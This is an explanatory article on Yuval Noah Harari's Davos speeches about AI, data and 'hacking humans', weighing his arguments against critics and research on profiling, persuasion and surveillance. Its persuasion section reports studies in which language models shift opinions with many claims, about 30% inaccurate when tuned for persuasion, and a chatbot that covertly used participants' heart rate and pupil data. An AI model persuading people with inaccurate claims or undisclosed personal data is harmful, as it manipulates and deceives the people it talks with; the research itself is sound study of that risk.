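# Yuval Noah Harari's Davos speeches on AI, data and hacking humans

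## The speaker, the three speeches and their audience

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian and the author of the bestsellers *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. He has given three main addresses on technology at the World Economic Forum's Annual Meeting in Davos, Switzerland: "Will the Future Be Human?" (2018), "How to Survive the 21st Century" (2020) and "An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity" (2026). In 2018 and 2020 he warned mainly about governments and companies that might use data to control everyone else. In 2026 he warned about AI itself, which he described as an agent that makes its own decisions. Misleading clips and quotations that present his warnings as plans have circulated online.

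Harari was born in Haifa in 1976, received his doctorate from Oxford in 2002 and teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to the author's note to his journal article *How to survive the 21st century*, which shares its title with his 2020 speech. He began as a specialist in world, medieval and military history. *Sapiens*, his survey of the whole human past, came out in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. In a 2018 New York Times profile, Nellie Bowles judged that the book offered nothing new as historical research, and attributed its appeal to its casual tone and the way it smoothly connected existing knowledge. It had sold more than eight million copies by then. At the 2026 session, the host said all his books together had sold over 50 million copies, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). By that time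 Harari was also a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. He is not trained in AI or biology, and his work on them synthesises other people's research.

The Annual Meeting brings political, business and academic leaders to Davos every January for several days of speeches and panels. In *Annual Meeting 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum counted close to 3,000 participants from 130 countries, among them nearly 65 heads of state and government and about 830 chief executives and chairs. Many sessions also stream live online, and the World Economic Forum (2025) planned for 400 media representatives on site. A Davos speaker therefore addresses both a hall full of people with the power to act on what they hear and a far larger public that may see only a minute of the speech.

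### The three speeches

Harari made his Davos debut on 24 January 2018, in a session listed for 15:15 on the World Economic Forum's page *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018). He took the main Congress Hall stage directly after the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and before the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as the blogger Danaylov (2018) noted in *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum*. Gillian Tett, then a senior journalist at the Financial Times, hosted the session. According to *False* (2022), by the fact-checking site Logically Facts, the speech's core claim was that whoever controls data will control the future. Harari argued that an elite with enough data, computing power and biological knowledge could "hack" human beings, meaning that it would know people better than they know themselves and could steer them.

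He returned to the Congress Hall on 23 January 2020, according to the photo caption above the full text in the World Economic Forum's *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). Bain's *Davos 2020* (2020) reports that Orit Gadiesh, the chairman of the consulting firm Bain & Company, led the session and that Mark Rutte, then prime minister of the Netherlands, joined the discussion. Harari named three threats to the survival of the species: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. He spent most of the time on technology, saying that the audience already knew about the other two. Without global cooperation, he said, AI could leave the world with a few rich technology hubs, some countries under their control, and regimes that watch everyone all the time.

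Harari almost certainly gave the 2026 speech on Tuesday 20 January. The Forum's live blog, *Live from Davos 2026* by Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues (2026), lists it among the events of the meeting's second day, and a photo caption in The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) gives the same date. Digital Watch dates it to 22 January. Irene Tracey, a neuroscientist and the vice-chancellor of Oxford, hosted the session. Harari argued that AI is an agent and no longer a tool, that it is coming to master everything made of words, and that every leader must soon decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons.

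Harari also joined a panel the same day with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi and Eric Xing, on whether humans can stay in control as AI systems become more autonomous. He said that nobody has experience of building a society of humans and AIs together, and asked for a "correction mechanism" in case it goes wrong. He also called human intelligence a "ridiculous analogy" for AI, since aeroplanes are not birds either. Markovitz and colleagues report that the remark got some laughs.

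Few sources cover the period between these appearances. Harari evidently missed 2019, since *Hacking Humans* (2020), a report from the Liechtenstein financial firm Kaiser Partner, describes him as back in 2020 after a one-year break. A 2024 biography from Yalta European Strategy, a Ukrainian political conference, lists only the 2018 and 2020 keynotes.

### What came from *Homo Deus*

Harari had presented most of the ideas in the 2018 speech eleven months earlier, in a New York talk on *Homo Deus* transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017). He said then that humans are learning to hack organisms as they once learned to hack computers, and that after four billion years of natural selection, human design would become the main force in evolution. The first inorganic life forms might follow. He also said that the rich could turn their wealth into biological superiority and split humanity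 into castes, while everyone else might sink into a "useless class". *A Big History of the Future*, Hesketh's review of the book, describes this class as most of humanity living under algorithms that are highly intelligent but not conscious.

Harari's technical premise is that the more biometric data a machine learning program receives, the better it will predict what a person feels and does. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in large numbers of examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as heart rate, blood pressure, eye movements or brain activity.

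In 2017, Harari used an e-reader as his example. Amazon's Kindle already recorded which pages people read slowly and where they stopped reading. Connecting it to face-recognition software, which Harari called technically feasible at the time, would let Amazon know when readers laughed or got bored. With sensors on or inside the body, which he thought would probably be possible in five to ten years, Amazon would know the emotional effect of every sentence. By the end of *War and Peace*, readers would have forgotten most of the book, but Amazon would have learned their personality types and how to trigger their emotions. It could then recommend what to study, whom to date or how to vote.

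Harari placed this within a history of authority. In medieval Europe, people looked to God for answers, through priests or scripture if they could not reach him directly. Over the last two or three centuries, humanism moved authority to human feelings, on the view that voters and customers know best. He said authority is now moving to data and those who process it, and he called the new creed "dataism". Its central idea is that enough data and computing power produce an algorithm that knows you better than you know yourself. With biological knowledge added, this is nearly the formula he put on the screen at Davos in 2020.

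Harari reused some examples with small changes. The fifty-year-old who cannot retrain as a software engineer was a taxi driver or a Walmart cashier in New York and a truck driver in Davos. The textile workers who lose their livelihoods were Bangladeshi in 2017 and Mexican in 2020. The World Economic Forum's billing also kept to the theme of the book, subtitled *A Brief History of Tomorrow*. It advertised a "history of the future" in 2018 and again for *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

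At Davos in 2018, Harari tied his material to the policy question of who should own data. According to Logically Facts, he pointed out that data is harder to regulate than land or machinery because it is everywhere and easy to copy. He was uneasy about both corporate and state ownership and admitted he had no answer. The question gave an audience of ministers and executives much more to discuss than a forecast that *Homo sapiens* would end within a century or two.

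### Why the audience liked it

Harari remained popular with the people his warnings concerned. When he toured the San Francisco Bay Area in autumn 2018, Bowles reported, Netflix chief executive Reed Hastings threw him a dinner party, and the leaders of X, the research division of Google's parent company Alphabet, invited him to speak. Bill Gates had praised his latest book in print, and Mark Zuckerberg had recommended him to a book club. Politicians welcomed him too. An earlier biography from Yalta European Strategy lists meetings with Macron, Merkel and the presidents of Argentina and Germany.

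When Bowles asked why, Harari worried that his message might not be threatening. He told her that, as a rule of thumb in history, anyone the elites coddle that much probably does not want to frighten them and can end up as their "intellectual entertainment". He also thought that some of his admirers were themselves frightened of what they were building. Bowles guessed that parts of Silicon Valley had already lost faith in democracy and so did not find Harari's picture of its decline especially alarming. Hastings talked more about Harari himself than about his message, saying that he carries no phone, spends long periods in silent meditation, and is "who we wish we were".

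Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, found the tech industry's infatuation with Harari strange, because Harari's argument undermines the business of selling advertising against people's attention. The technology writer John Battelle had urged the industry to read *Homo Deus* a year and a half earlier. In Battelle Media's *When Tech Loves Its Fiercest Critics, Buyer Beware*, he called Harari "tech's favorite self-flagellant". According to Harari and his publisher, younger employees at X asked whether their work was making society less free, while executives generally thought their effect was positive.

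This testimony comes from a handful of people and concerns executives, so it does not explain the politicians' response. But the text of the 2020 speech suggests a reason that would apply to both groups. Harari told the hall that the powerful would not be safe under total surveillance, since Stalin's state had watched the communist elite more closely than anyone. "Just ask Jeff Bezos", he added, referring to that week's reports that the Amazon founder's phone had been hacked through a WhatsApp message from the Saudi crown prince's account. He proposed agreeing on global rules, which is close to the Forum's own creed, and ended by hoping that humanity could rely on "the leaders assembled here". The audience therefore heard that it was both a likely victim and the best hope of rescue. That made the speech easy to applaud, as did the fact that no company in the room had to give anything up.

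The speech mixed flattery with criticism. Harari named Facebook, Google, Netflix, Amazon and Alibaba as firms that already use algorithms to tell people what to read, watch or buy, and he accused the US president of falsely teaching that people must choose between nationalism and globalism.

### How the warnings became plans

Harari's image online was very different. By March 2022 the comedian JP Sears had asked in a YouTube video whether Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, was the most dangerous man in the world. Schwab was by then the chief villain of the "Great Reset" theory. The Forum had given that name to its pandemic recovery proposals in June 2020, and believers in the theory held that an elite had engineered the pandemic to seize power. Sears used clips mainly from the 2018 speech, called Harari a "reptile", and made him appear to lay out a scheme to dominate the population through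 "organism hacking".

Logically Facts compared the clips with the full speech and rated the claim false. The clips left out every sentence that made the speech a warning. Harari had said that digital dictatorships might arise "if we are not careful", and that a tiny elite might come to control the future of life if nobody regulated the ownership of data. He had also cautioned against giving governments too much power, a view many of Sears's viewers would presumably have shared. When Harari says that "we" are learning to hack humans, he means humanity, but Sears framed the clips so that "we" meant the Forum.

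Two other notorious quotations did not come from Davos. One is in an Instagram video of November 2023, in which Harari seems to propose drugs and computer games for people who are "meaningless, worthless". Malashenko (2023), in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'*, traced it to a March 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman had asked about the social consequences if technology made people superfluous. Harari replied that he had no solution, offered drugs and games as a "best guess" about what would fill people's time, noted that this was already happening, and then called it "just a wild guess". The video kept "best guess" but omitted Kahneman's question, Harari's admission that he had no solution, and the "wild guess" remark.

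The other quotation, that "we just don't need the vast majority of the population", comes from an interview with the TED Audio Collective. The Journal, an Irish news site, supplied the missing context. Harari was contrasting the present with the mid-twentieth century, when Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin all needed millions of workers and soldiers to build the futures they wanted. A few minutes later he called this outlook "dystopian" and suggested that it might never happen if societies paid people for raising children and building communities.

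In May 2023 Harari said in an interview that AI, unlike the printing press, can create new ideas and "can even write a new Bible". Snopes documented how the website Slay News similarly distorted this remark into a call by a top Forum official to have scripture "rewritten". The site also used his phrase about religions that are "actually correct". Another fact-checker, Kirmani, showed that the phrase came from a dry joke. Harari's point was that religions have always claimed a superhuman intelligence wrote their book, and with AI a religion might soon be right that the author was not human.

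The fact-checkers are right about what Harari meant, but his way of speaking makes it needlessly easy for a hostile editor to misrepresent him. He tends to describe a future he fears in the present tense and the first person plural, and he often qualifies the statement a sentence or several minutes later. At the Carnegie Council, for example, he said of human beings, "We are learning how to engineer them and how to manufacture them", which sounds like a progress report if the clip ends there.

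Most of these posts gave Harari a role alongside the quotation, such as "lead adviser" to the Forum or, in a Newspunch story that Haag and Ross (2022) examined, Schwab's "right-hand man". He has held no such post. Yann Zopf, the Forum's head of media, told Kirmani that Harari was neither an employee nor an adviser, and Malashenko did not find his name on the Forum's governance page. Zopf also told Fortune (2022) that the organisation had received more death threats than he could count, and that he decided largely by intuition which rumours to answer. Slay News linked to Harari's biography on the Forum's website as evidence that he was an adviser. *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* (Summers, 2023) quotes a Forum spokesperson who told Reuters in December 2022 that the page "simply means he attended one of our events".

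## The argument that humans can be hacked

Most of Harari's warnings in 2018 and 2020 depend on the claim that humans can be hacked. He argued for it step by step in 2018 and condensed the argument into a formula in 2020.

"Organisms are algorithms," Harari told the 2018 audience, according to TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity*, and he called this the big insight of the modern life sciences. An algorithm is a series of steps that turns an input into an output. Harari argued that the body produces fear or desire this way, through chemistry, so someone could in principle work out the steps. Sensors can turn activity in the body into electronic signals for a computer to store. With enough computing power, a program can compare one person's signals with those of millions of others and find patterns no human would notice. Harari concluded that such a system would understand people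 better than they understand themselves. Its owners could then predict what people want, manipulate their emotions and make decisions for them.

Harari's main example was himself. The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* reports that he came out as gay at 21, after years of denial. He thought an algorithm that tracked his eye movements, blood pressure and brain activity while he watched videos would have detected this much earlier. In future, he said, teenagers might hide the truth from their classmates and even from themselves, but not from "Amazon, or Alibaba, or the secret police". The example shows that a program does not need to be very sophisticated to infer something that a person in denial does not recognise. It also favours his argument, because sexual attraction is strong and fairly stable, and it affects where people look. An opinion about tax policy probably has much weaker physical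 effects.

### The formula

In his 2020 speech, Harari gave the formula B × C × D = AHH. B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power and D for data, and their product, AHH, is the ability to hack humans. He said it might be the defining equation of life in the twenty-first century.

Harari's formula multiplies biological knowledge, computing power and data rather than adding them, so a government that understood no biology could not hack people, however much data it had. If one factor is small, the result stays small unless the others grow enough to make up for it. This fits Harari's explanation of why the Gestapo and the KGB never managed to hack whole populations. In the speech published by the World Economic Forum, he said they wanted to, but nobody understood biology well enough or had the computing power and data.

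Nobody can calculate anything with the formula, because its factors have no units. But it implies that all three factors are necessary, which researchers can test. A system with no knowledge of biology and no data about a person, for example, should have no power over that person.

### From reading life to redesigning it

In his 2018 speech, Harari went further, saying, "Once you can hack something, you can usually also engineer it." He expected engineered bodies, brains and minds to be the main products of the century's economy. He said that ownership of land had once divided people into aristocrats and commoners, and ownership of machines had later divided them into capitalists and workers. If too few people owned the data, he warned, humanity would split into different species. He predicted that within a century or two, beings more different from us than we are from Neanderthals or chimpanzees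 would dominate the earth.

In 2020 he said this might go wrong because armies and companies would probably enhance intelligence and discipline, which they need, and neglect compassion and artistic sensitivity. He called this a possibility, not a prophecy.

The step from predicting people to redesigning them is the weakest in the argument, because the two take different kinds of knowledge. Meteorologists can forecast a storm without being able to create one. A record of someone's pulse and eye movements might predict what she will buy without showing which gene or brain circuit to change so that she wants something else. Harari's "usually" is true of computers, which engineers design to be reprogrammable, but nobody designed the human body that way. A split into species would also require enhanced and unenhanced people to stop having children together for a long time, and concentrated ownership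 of data does not by itself explain why they would.

### Gleiser's and Narayanan's objections

The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2018) replied to the 2018 speech about a month later in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*. He argued that every instrument has limited precision and misses whatever lies beyond it. He thought it highly implausible that anyone could monitor some 85 billion neurons and the chemical signals crossing trillions of synapses. In his view, scientists will produce an incomplete map of the brain and body, and Harari confused the map with the territory.

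The objection seriously weakens the idea of engineering new creatures, which might well require something close to a complete map. It is much less of a problem for the idea of predicting and steering people. A bookseller can predict what a customer will buy next without knowing anything about the customer's neurons. Gleiser himself granted that governments and corporations may not need such detail "to do a lot of damage", and he found that outlook more realistic than Harari's.

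He also hoped that customers would push companies to behave ethically, as when several firms cut ties with the National Rifle Association that month. Such pressure might restrain a retailer, but it would not help people in a dictatorship, who have no choice about handing over their data. Harari had also already suggested that others would willingly give up their data in return for better healthcare.

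The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan was much harsher in her 2022 Current Affairs article, *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*. She called Harari a "science populist" who tells gripping stories and leaves out the doubt. She argued that nobody can infer emotions from bodily measurements without knowing the context, because an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat harder. She also objected to how he presents speculation. In *Homo Deus*, Harari attributes the view that organisms are data processors to "Dataists", then adds that it has conquered most of the scientific establishment. Narayanan found that his footnote for this claim cites four books, three of them by non-scientists.

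Her political objection is the most interesting one. If people believe that surveillance technology knows them better than they know themselves, they may accept its results even when they are wrong. Harari would then be promoting the products of the companies he warns about. This objection seems right, though limited. A firm that sells emotion-reading software could quote his 2020 line "we are now hackable animals" in its advertising.

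But Narayanan also wrote that Google and Facebook have "found a way to manipulate us" by monitoring what people do online. She therefore accepted a good part of Harari's conclusion while rejecting his explanation for it. Her objections count against the claim that machines can read minds, but not against the claim that they can influence people, which they could do without understanding anyone.

The biologist Jerry Coyne defended Harari in part in *A critique of Yuval Harari's popular-science writing* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022). Coyne had not read the books, but on Narayanan's evidence he would have called Harari "careless" and not a fraud. He also thought she attacked a straw man when she pointed out that low activity of one gene, MAO-A, does not make everyone violent. Coyne answered that nobody claims it does, and that an engineered change could still alter behaviour on average. On that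 view, genetic engineering could make a trait more or less likely in a population, but this is much less than designing a new kind of person.

### Does the machine know you better than you do?

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell published the best-known study on this question. They used a computer model to predict 86,220 volunteers' scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire from the Facebook pages the volunteers had liked. The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Judgements by the volunteers' Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. With about 300 likes, the model was roughly as accurate as a spouse.

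This shows that a program can know people better than their friends do, at least on a questionnaire. Harari claims that it can know people better than they know themselves, which the main test could not show. The test treated the volunteers' own answers as correct, so every disagreement counted as the program's mistake. A closer test of his claim used outcomes such as substance use, some of which the program predicted better than the volunteers' questionnaire scores did. But those scores measured personality, and they are a much cruder guide than what people know about their own drinking.

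Large language models have since made this kind of profiling easier, though not necessarily more accurate. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate people's personalities from their Facebook status updates, without training the models for the task. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's self-ratings.

Harari's personal example has the same problem with the answers used to check predictions. TechTalks supported it by citing software that classifies photographed faces as gay or straight. Such software learns from people who already know their orientation and have stated it. Success with them does not show that it would have recognised a boy in denial. To show that, researchers would have to record predictions, wait several years and see who came out.

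Reading emotions is harder still. A 2019 review of research on facial expressions by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not. A scowl is therefore only weak evidence of anger. Pulse and pupil size raise the same difficulty. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) fed both to a chatbot and described them as ambiguous hints about context, not direct measurements of emotion. So B, biological knowledge, still looks like the small factor in Harari's formula.

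### The bracelet

Harari used an example that depends on reading emotions in both 2018 and 2020. In the 2020 version, every North Korean has to wear a bracelet that monitors blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity all day. A man listening to the leader's speech on the radio claps and smiles, but the bracelet shows that he is angry, and the next day he is in the gulag.

Suppose engineers build a far better sensor than any that exists now, and 25 million people wear it. In this invented example, 1% of the wearers are secretly angry, and the sensor correctly classifies 95% of the angry wearers and 95% of the others.

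| | Flagged as angry | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly angry | 237,500 | 12,500 | 250,000 |
| Not angry | 1,237,500 | 23,512,500 | 24,750,000 |
| Total | 1,475,000 | 23,525,000 | 25,000,000 |

Only about 16% of the people it flags are angry. There are so many more calm people than angry ones that the 5% of calm people it flags by mistake outnumber the 95% of angry people it flags correctly.

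The bracelet takes more than one reading, however. If the police act only when two readings both indicate anger, and the errors are independent, they flag 225,625 angry people and only 61,875 others, which raises the share of flagged people who are angry to about 78%. But the errors would often repeat, because someone who has a heart condition or drinks strong coffee could set off the same false alarm during every speech.

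A tyrant may not mind false alarms. The proportion of angry people in the flagged group is sixteen times as high as in the population, so the secret police would have a useful list to start from. The bracelet could also frighten people into obedience if they merely believed it worked. However, the regime would be suspecting nearly 6% of its people, probably including loyal officers it needs. The example still works as a warning about terror, but it no longer shows that the state knows what its people feel, because much of the bracelet's power would come from the threat of the gulag.

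### Can it manipulate you?

The evidence that machines can change people's minds is much stronger. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people took part in 600 short online debates. Each participant argued an assigned side of a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

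When GPT-4 had personal information about the person it was debating, the odds that the person came to agree with it more were 81.2% higher than in an ordinary debate between two humans. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 26.0% to 160.7%. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was 21.9% and not statistically significant. Humans who received the information did no better than humans who did not.

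This result is weaker support for Harari than it first appeared, when personal data seemed to turn an average debater into an excellent one. The relevant comparison for his formula is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it, and the original article miscalculated the P value for that comparison as 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, recalculated it as 0.07. They estimate that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to tell whether personal data helped a lot or not at all.

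Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also appeared in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial opinion and a written explanation of it, and the most elaborate trained a second model to pick replies using nine further facts about the person.

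Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting tuned for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and would move those who initially disagreed by 26.5. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

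Much of the same team tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations. The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. It also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, measured against a control group.

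The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, but they needed about 95 seconds to write a message of 54 words, while the AI wrote about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

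These results support Harari's conclusion but count against his formula. Machines can shift opinions better than the best human debaters, at least in text, but they do it mainly by producing many claims quickly. They rely almost entirely on computing power, using no biology and very little data about the listener. It is also debatable whether this amounts to hacking. Giving someone thirty true facts is ordinary argument, while giving them thirty claims without caring which are true is closer to manipulation, and the listeners could barely tell the difference.

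### How much does personal data add?

Smaller studies have found mixed results on whether personal data makes persuasion more effective. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so using an inaccurate profile may be worse than using none. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a chatbot that personalised its arguments did worse than a plain one, but a version that combined personalisation with statistics did best.

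Defenders of Harari could reply that these experiments used limited data, such as age and party affiliation, rather than a continuous record of someone's heartbeat. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing what he described. In their experiment, 24 people wore virtual reality headsets with built-in sensors, and each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size. The participants did not know about this until halfway through.

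People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of the 46 without it (26%). Before participants knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when sensing was on. They were still not good at spotting the sensing after they learned about it. One said that during the chat "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

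This result is the closest so far to what Harari describes, and it is worth repeating in a larger study. But when the researchers switched the sensing on, they also told the chatbot to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Those instructions alone might have made it more persuasive, perhaps by making it more assertive, since it asked fewer questions with sensing on. A better test would keep the instructions but give the chatbot someone else's heartbeat data. If it persuaded people just as well, the biometric data would have added nothing.

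Making decisions for people, the last power on Harari's list, requires even less knowledge. Narayanan found no peer-reviewed evidence that algorithms can predict how well someone will do a job, but companies had already used such algorithms to screen millions of applicants.

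## Data colonies, digital dictatorships and the useless class

Harari's political warnings are about who would hold the power to hack humans and what would happen to everyone else. In 2018 he spoke mainly about who owns data and the prospect of dictatorship. In 2020 he also warned about countries that foreigners control through data, and a class of people no employer needs.

### Who should own data

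In his 2018 speech, Harari treated data as the successor to land and machinery, but left open who should own it. He opposed having governments take it from Google, Facebook and Amazon, because this might curb the companies but create digital dictatorships. As TechTalks quotes him, he did not think governments were ready "to be entrusted with the future of life", since many politicians seemed unable to offer any meaningful vision of it. TechTalks described it as regrettable that he had not considered giving data back to users.

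Data differs from land in a way that weakens the argument, because two companies can hold the same medical records and both make full use of them, while only one farmer can plant a field in a given season. Owning data therefore gives less power to shut others out. A company that has the records but few computers may also get little from them. User ownership would also achieve less than it seems to, because if enough people share their data, a company can guess a great deal about a similar person who refuses.

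In *Making data colonialism liveable*, the media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2019) discuss a proposal that avoids the question of ownership. The legal scholar Julie Cohen calls it "semantic discontinuity", meaning a legal limit on combining separate sets of data to draw conclusions that people never agreed to. For example, a pharmacy could keep its sales records and a phone company its location records, but nobody could merge them to work out who is ill. Couldry and Mejias like the idea but doubt it will become law, because companies collect data in order to combine it.

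### Whether AI favours dictatorship

Harari also argued that democracies did better than dictatorships in the twentieth century because distributed information processing worked better with the technology of the time. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship gathers both in one place. Harari warned that machine learning might "swing the pendulum in the opposite direction" by making centralised processing far more efficient, and that people would then live under digital dictatorships if democracy could not adapt.

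The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument in 1945, that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. AI would help a planner with the calculations, but the planner also needs true information. A factory manager who fears punishment will report that production is on target, and a faster computer at the ministry will not correct the false figure. Satellites and sensors can sometimes collect the information without relying on the manager, though people also learn to behave differently when they are measured.

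Harari is also too quick to infer how a society is governed from how it processes data. He was right to expect concentration, but companies can centralise data inside a democracy, and the computing power that AI needs has largely been concentrated this way. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

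There is better evidence that AI helps existing dictatorships. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese records of protests with government purchases of facial-recognition software, and found that local governments bought more of it after unrest. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it had less effect in places that had bought more of the software. The firms that won the contracts also went on to develop more commercial products, so repression and the AI industry strengthened each other. These findings support Harari's fear about surveillance. His larger forecast, that dictatorships will outperform democracies, would need different evidence, such as faster growth or better public services in the countries that centralise most.

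### Two routes to a data colony

In his 2020 speech, published by the World Economic Forum, Harari compared AI with the industrial revolution. Britain and Japan industrialised early, then conquered and exploited much of the world. He expected AI to enrich a few technology hubs in the same way, while other countries would "either go bankrupt or become exploited data-colonies".

Harari said a country might go bankrupt if automation makes it cheaper to produce textiles or cars in California than in Mexico. A country might also become a data colony, because "when you have enough data you don't need to send soldiers." In twenty years, he said, somebody in San Francisco or Beijing might know the medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in that country, including their affairs and corrupt dealings.

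Economists have studied the first route by looking at industrial robots, and the results conflict. Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) found that robots in American factories reduced employment in the parts of Mexico most exposed to competition from them, a case very close to Harari's example. But *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (2023), by Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers, found that rich countries imported more from poorer ones as they adopted robots, because cheaper production let their industries expand and they needed more materials and parts. Both studies use data from before the recent advances in AI, so a general return of manufacturing to rich countries because of AI remains a forecast.

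The second route requires very little new technology. Intelligence services have always collected compromising secrets, and AI would mainly let them do it to a whole political class at once. But blackmail works best on a few people, so the threat to a single candidate or judge is much more plausible than control of an entire country. If a foreign power threatened hundreds of judges and politicians, one of them would probably soon go to the press. It would also have less leverage if a rival power had the same files and could publish them first.

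### The debate with Ren Zhengfei

Two days before the speech, Harari had discussed these ideas with Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2019. According to the transcript in Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020), Harari called the competition between the United States and China "an imperial arms race" that might very soon create data colonies. He saw state surveillance in China, "surveillance capitalism" in the United States, and no serious third competitor. An audience member objected that China's applications were all civilian. Harari answered that European imperialism had not clearly separated trade from conquest either.

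Ren was much more optimistic. He said people had once feared textile machines, steamships and trains, but the fears disappeared as industrial society progressed. He said AI would create wealth, and that sharing it fairly was a matter for policy and law. He called China "just a toddler" in the research and computing that AI requires, and thought the Americans were worrying too much. When the host asked whether Huawei already knew people better than they knew themselves, he said he was not sure this would ever be possible but would not dismiss it, then talked about remote-controlled mines.

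Ren had an interest in playing down Chinese power, since he expected further American sanctions that year. Steamships were also an odd example to reassure people with, because they carried the soldiers of the empires Harari had in mind. Fear of steamships may have faded in Europe, but people in the colonies had good reason to stay afraid.

The Jerusalem Post's *The human mind is in danger of being hacked* misattributes one remark from the debate and changes the meaning of another. It credits Ren with saying that technology can work both ways, since citizens can build surveillance tools too. Harari makes this point in both Huawei's transcript and the one made from New China TV's *Huawei CEO Ren Zhengfei looks to future shaped by new technologies* (2020). He suggested that engineers build an AI that watches for government corruption, or an "anti-virus for the mind" that warns people when somebody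 is trying to manipulate them. The newspaper also reported that Ren did not think anyone could hack a person's soul, but Ren was responding to the idea that electronic implants would turn humans into gods. He said there was no need to worry about that, because people may die at 80 and their souls cannot simply continue.

### Data colonies and data colonialism

Harari uses "data colony" to mean a country, while Couldry and Mejias use the similar phrase "data colonialism" for something that happens to people everywhere, including Americans and Chinese. It can happen without a foreign power blackmailing a judge. In a talk, Couldry and Mejias (2019) defined it as "an emerging order for the appropriation of human life", which allows the continuous extraction of data for profit. A fitness app that turns its users' morning runs into a product would be a small example.

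Couldry and Mejias do not use "colonialism" as a metaphor. European empires seized land and labour, which helped make industrial capitalism possible. They think companies are now taking daily life as the raw material for capitalism's next stage, though they do not claim that this is as violent as historical colonialism.

Couldry and Mejias treat Harari as an ally against "dataism", the creed he described in *Homo Deus*. *Making data colonialism liveable* adopts his description of the fight against dataism as "the most urgent political and economic project" of the century. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022), they again take dataism seriously, but they place it in a history of colonialism that began five hundred years ago and see it as the latest of many justifications for taking other people's resources.

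Their 2022 survey also reports the sociologist Antonio Casilli's warning that people who call every unequal relation between countries colonial end up treating formerly colonised countries as mere victims. Casilli was not criticising Harari, but the warning could apply to an example Harari gave in the debate with Ren. Harari imagined foreigners holding files on every judge in Brazil or Egypt, and in his example neither country responds. But Brazil was among the countries using the European Union's data protection regulation as a model for new legislation.

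### Who holds the computing power

The inequality between countries that Harari predicted now largely exists, at least in hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia.

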